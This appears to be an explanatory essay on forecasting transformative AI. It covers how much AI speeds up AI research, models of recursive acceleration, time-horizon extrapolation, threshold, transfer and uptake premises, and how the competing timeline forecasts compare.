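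METR (2026) found a similar problem in a survey it published in May. Participants reported that AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People may spend the time they save on tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without agents, the agents multiply the pace of progress by $1/0.6^a$, where $a$ measures how strongly progress depends on staff rather than compute. By the same reasoning, the answer about compute gives $1/0.7^{1-a}$. The two expressions are equal when $a$ is about 0.41, and the agents then raise the pace by 23%.

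That is close to Todd's 1.2-fold and to the 17% difference between the two indices. The match may be luck, since hypothetical answers are unreliable and the 17% could be noise. By the same formula, AI alone would double the pace only if it made researchers five or six times as productive. Anthropic's staff report more than that, but Greenblatt's estimate from the spring was far lower. The internal models are newer and stronger than those he assessed, so the gap between the estimates may have narrowed.

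### When does the loop keep accelerating?

AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. Better AI gets more research done, but further improvements become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ all the research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS,$$

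where $k$ is a constant. The equation on the right means that AI does all the research, and that its output is proportional to its quality. The exponent $r$ measures how much improvement a given amount of research buys.

To double $S$, developers have to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, while the AI that does the research has become twice as productive. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

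$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the last. At $r = 1.2$ this factor is 0.89 and progress accelerates, while at $r = 0.8$ it is 1.19 and progress slows down. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes five months.

| $r$ | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 months | 31 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.0 | 25 months | 50 months | 5 months |
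| 0.8 | 36 months | 123 months | 24 months |

Small differences in $r$ have little effect at first but soon have a large one. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 46 months. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so the model must fail before then, but it could still be accurate for several fast doublings.

We can't tell from METR's result which row applies. A twofold speed-up is compatible with $r = 0.8$, in which case the extra pace would fade unless people kept adding staff or compute. Estimating $r$ directly would require good data on how fast algorithms improve, and Ho and colleagues' range for that rate is far too wide to be useful.

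### Compute, experiments and people

The model's biggest omission is computing power. If research follows the formula with $a = 0.39$ and compute stays fixed, doubling the quality of AI no longer doubles the supply of research. It increases it only by a factor of $2^{0.39}$, or 1.3. Each doubling of $S$ then takes

$$2^{\,1/r \,-\, a}$$

times as long as the last. At $r = 1.2$ this is about 1.36, so the loop that accelerated before now slows down. To accelerate on fixed compute, $r$ would have to be above 2.6.

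More compute can make up for this. With $r = 1.2$ and a doubling time of five months, compute for research would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to keep the pace steady. Training compute has been growing four- to sixfold a year, so if compute for experiments grows as fast, the loop could keep accelerating as long as developers can pay for the compute. The feedback loop therefore depends on the same spending as the ordinary trend. But the exponent of 0.39 comes from one rough estimate, and better AI might learn more from each experiment.

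METR looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of compute, experiments, data or new algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. OpenAI is more cautious and expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from growing as fast as the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

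Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a training run needs three months to show whether an idea works at full scale, a researcher who thinks of the next idea ten times as fast still has to wait for the result. Running many experiments at once helps only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

AI doesn't do all the research yet. OpenAI's staff told the company that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some researchers working on pretraining had developed ideas together with an agent. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would become at most ten times as fast if people did the rest at their old speed.

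Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. AI would then also have to choose which ideas to pursue. An OpenAI pretraining researcher still thinks he is better than AI agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but he isn't at all sure this will last.

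## What must be added to a trend before it supports a forecast of revolutionary change?

Even if AI takes over its own research and time horizons keep doubling, a trend line gives a forecaster only the future value of one number. To predict a change like the industrial revolution, the forecaster also needs three bridging premises, which are claims that connect that number to events in the world.

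- **Threshold:** some particular level of the indicator is enough.
- **Transfer:** AI that reaches this level on tests also reaches it in the other work that matters.
- **Uptake:** people and companies adopt such AI fast enough to transform the economy.

If each of the three premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be $0.7^3$, or about 34%. They probably aren't independent, since companies will adopt AI sooner if it handles unfamiliar work well. A premise can also fail in a way that only delays the change.

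### How long a task is long enough?

If the indicator keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date at which it reaches a target is

$$\text{date} = \text{today} + d \cdot \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current level}},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Take a current level of 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR could measure reliably in May 2026, and count 2,000 working hours in a year.

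| Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Changing the target from a month to a year adds 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 10 months for the first target and 21 for the second. The choice of target therefore matters at least as much as the doubling time, although only the doubling time comes from measurements. (Starting from the 40-hour work week reported for GPT-6 Astra would take 1.3 doublings off each row.)

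Forecasters sometimes revise both a trend's doubling time and the level it must reach. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised the AI Futures Project's forecast for an "automated coder", which they define as AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mainly because of METR's newer data. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

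If the 80% horizon starts at four hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the shorter doubling time moves the forecast date 16 months earlier. The lower target, which is based on an impression of one model, moves it another six months earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, doubt that anyone can tell which point on a trend line would bring revolutionary change. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* they accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that nobody can work out in advance how well a language model will play chess at a given perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. People have to run the model to find out, and they think the same is true of the point at which AI becomes able to kill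 everyone.

Karnofsky similarly argues that someone who didn't know how humans mature could watch a child until age eight without realising that the child was about a third of the way to being able to start a business.

No chart contains the threshold for transformative AI. But when an indicator grows exponentially, even a wide range of possible thresholds corresponds to a fairly short range of dates. If transformative AI needs a time horizon somewhere between one working month and ten working years, the top of the range is 120 times the bottom, which is only 6.9 doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months. The uncertainty matters much more if growth slows, or if AI lacks something essential that longer tasks don't measure, in which case no time horizon would be enough.

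The AI Futures Project now considers it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026).

Planners can also use thresholds more modestly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such a threshold is easier to defend because crossing it only gives governments a reason to reconsider their timelines.

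### Thresholds that don't depend on task length

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast software engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The waiting time is then

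$$5 \cdot \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which leads to May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in their full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters far more.

| Current uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | survey of Anthropic's staff | autumn 2027 |

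This method replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. That seems to be an improvement, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up programmers today, but nobody can yet observe an automated coder.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objects more broadly to extrapolating from what AI can do now. He thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, for example, Frey and Osborne expected computers to handle only work for which a programmer could write explicit rules. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics.

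For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which runs on the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations per second and uses about $10^{24}$ in its first 30 years. Developers already have that much computing power, so what they lack is an equally good learning algorithm. It took evolution far fewer than $10^{45}$ operations to find one. Erdil assumes that finding another is equally likely to take any order of magnitude of computing between what developers have used so far and $10^{45}$ operations.

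If they have used $10^{30}$ operations and use a thousand times as much by 2030, they cover three of the 15 remaining powers of ten:

$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%.$$

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The answer doesn't depend much on the starting point. If developers have used only $10^{26}$ operations, the lowest figure Erdil considers plausible, the fraction is 3/19, or 16%. The assumption that every power of ten is equally likely matters much more, and there is no direct evidence for it. Still, the calculation answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because the brain shows that a finite amount of computing is enough for human-level intelligence, even if nobody knows which program to run.

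### When does a first step count as progress?

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on early machine translation, warned that going from not doing something to doing it badly is much easier than going from doing it badly to doing it well. Hubert Dreyfus developed this warning into the idea of a first-step fallacy, which his brother Stuart compared to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be making progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), disputing that success at narrow tasks is a step towards general intelligence.

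A series of measurements can test Bar-Hillel's warning. If later steps are much harder than the first, progress should slow as tasks get longer. Progress on METR's tasks hasn't slowed. The time horizon has grown from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, more than nine doublings, and the recent doublings have come faster than the early ones. Many measured steps are therefore much better evidence than one impressive demonstration.

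A trend can continue without ever leading to revolutionary change, just as a monkey that climbed a taller tree every year would never reach the moon. More measurements on the same kind of task can't rule this out. Only results on other kinds of work can, and those are mixed. Naam finds that agents at OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks of 16 and nine minutes, respectively, while Tesla's driving improves several times more slowly than AI's performance on software.

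Slow progress in one necessary field can delay a revolution by years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it takes 14 months to go from 16 hours to a working month, which is 3.4 doublings. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, a physical skill that needs the same number of doublings takes more than five and a half years.

In *The First-Step Fallacy*, from early 2025, Bergstrom and West accused AI companies of treating further progress as inevitable because recent progress had been surprisingly fast. They mocked people who say language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. By 2026, though, AI systems were earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

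Bergstrom and West argued that trouble would come soon because developers would run out of human writing, and models trained on other models' output would get worse, like a page photocopied a hundred times. Experiments have produced this second effect, called model collapse. But neither METR's series nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has slowed since, perhaps because reinforcement learning gives models new information whenever software checks their answers.

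Their argument about rare events has held up better. They quote the writer Ted Chiang's example of a self-driving car that crashes into an overturned lorry, which a person would avoid after one driving lesson. Waymo's cars had a milder form of the same problem in San Francisco, where they were stranded when traffic lights went dark.

Bergstrom and West also show Google's AI giving $67,254 as the average annual earnings of someone paid $50 an hour, though full-time work at that rate pays about $104,000. The mistake is embarrassing, but inferring a lasting limit from one bad answer is the first-step fallacy in reverse.

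The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by Fisher and Severini, gives a more specific reason to doubt transfer. He argues that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, as in much of management or design, AI has to learn mostly from what people do in similar situations, so it won't do better than they do. This fits the weak results on tasks that need judgement. But AI that only matched people could still change the economy a great deal if it cost far less.

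### From capable AI to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", think adoption will be slow even if AI becomes very capable. Sarma and colleagues list two possible causes of delay besides regulation and limits on manufacturing. Companies have to reorganise their work, and productivity can fall while they do so before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Workers and the public may also resist.

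Software companies should be among the first to benefit, but even their output can lag. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October Ars Technica report about a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review it fast enough. If agents write four times as much code but reviewers approve the same number of changes each week, the company ships no more than before.

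AI Forecast Ledger also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. This is weak evidence of slow uptake, since a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow very fast. The study of coding agents is more direct evidence about output, though better AI could take over some of the reviewing.

Acemoglu tried to put a number on the whole economy. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from its parts: AI can do about 20% of tasks by wages, automation pays for 23% of those, and it cuts the total cost of each by about 15%. That gives

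$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.85} - 1\right) \approx 0.8\%.$$

Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of the language models of the time. But he objects that it keeps the list of tasks fixed for a decade, although AI will learn to do many things it can't do now.

He is right about the list, but a longer one wouldn't produce a revolution by itself. Suppose AI could do 60% of tasks, it was profitable to automate 80% of those, and automation cut their cost by 30%. The same formula gives a gain of 21% over ten years, or less than two extra percentage points of growth a year. One-off cost savings can't sustain a tenfold acceleration, which would raise growth from about 3% a year to 30% and double the economy every 2.6 years instead of every 23.

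### Explosive growth and harder ideas

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made a case for such growth that depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, including research, companies could turn output into extra workers by buying computers, and the loop would start again.

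This is the feedback loop in AI research applied to the whole economy, and it is limited in the same way. If some essential work still needs people, the loop can go no faster than they do that work.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that very fast growth would last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

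He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

But chips kept improving for those 43 years because companies increased their research effort enough to compensate. Thorstad thinks they can't keep doing so. Davidson argues that AI could supply the extra researchers, and if the amount of useful AI research doubled every year, it would hardly matter that research productivity halves every ten years. Drug research is different because clinical trials take a long time however many researchers there are.

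Thorstad is also arguing against something more extreme than an industrial revolution: a future in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He explicitly separates this from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. He calculates that even something that doubles every two years needs 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Time horizons that double every four months need only 40 months. That is fast enough to answer his worry about speed, but an AI that can complete tasks a thousand times longer isn't necessarily a thousand times more intelligent.

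### Same charts, different dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that in December 2025 the project pushed back its forecast for automated coding to around 2030 and for superintelligence to 2034. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was November 2027.

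METR's assessment of Anthropic then brought the dates forward again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

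One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's effect has reached 1.7, and gives a median date of February 2027. This relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model, and it treats METR's rough judgement as exact. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which seem more reliable.

Here are their forecasts beside several others. The figures for Metaculus, the survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel come from Sarma and colleagues.

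| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | General AI by the site's own criteria | median about 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | median 2047 |
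| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation could be fully automated | median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2025 | AI comparable to a "technology of the century" | by 2040 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Extra output from AI | 0.7% over ten years |

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could still be right about 2040. Such a researcher needs little transfer beyond computer work and almost no uptake, because the company that builds it is its first user. White-collar automation requires transfer to every office job, and machines that outperform people at every task also need capable hands. Only the panel's and Acemoglu's forecasts concern effects on society, which also depend on uptake.

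Some pairs of forecasts are much harder to reconcile. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, Acemoglu's estimate could hold only if companies left it almost unused until the mid-2030s. The survey's two medians, which are 69 years apart, are also hard to reconcile. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers adopt, so the gap probably comes from the wording, as in the 2016 survey.

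In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz also complains that people use "timelines" for different milestones. He disagrees only slightly with the AI Futures Project about when a superhuman researcher will arrive, putting the chance for 2027 a little under 50%. He thinks the shift towards earlier dates after METR's assessment is overdue and in the right direction, but worries that some people are taking it too far.

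Forecasters can disagree widely even when they share a definition. In August, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project used the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but their median dates for its arrival ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

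The AI Futures Project's forecasters also assume in their dates that nobody deliberately slows development, although they call for a slowdown. They are estimating how soon AI could arrive, and it may arrive much later.

### Which history is relevant?

Fisher and Severini think such disputes are mostly about history. People have to decide whether a machine can be intelligent, how far back to look for patterns, and whether innovations will keep outpacing bottlenecks. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations. Davidson's argument requires innovations to grow faster, so that each advance makes the next one easier.

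The choice of period or example can determine the forecast. Growth has sped up since prehistory, but productivity growth has slowed in most industrial countries in recent decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electric power suggests long delays, while the spread of ChatGPT suggests short ones.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of these questions has a scientific answer. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier within a year as new measurements came in, so evidence does change people's minds about thresholds. Fisher and Severini's claim fits uptake better, because there has been only one industrial revolution to learn from.

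They also point out that belief in transformative AI can help bring it about. Companies that expect it fear that a competitor will build it first, so they spend more. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that the firms investing most are often those making the boldest forecasts. These firms' spending is a good reason to expect more computing power, but it isn't independent evidence that their forecasts are right.
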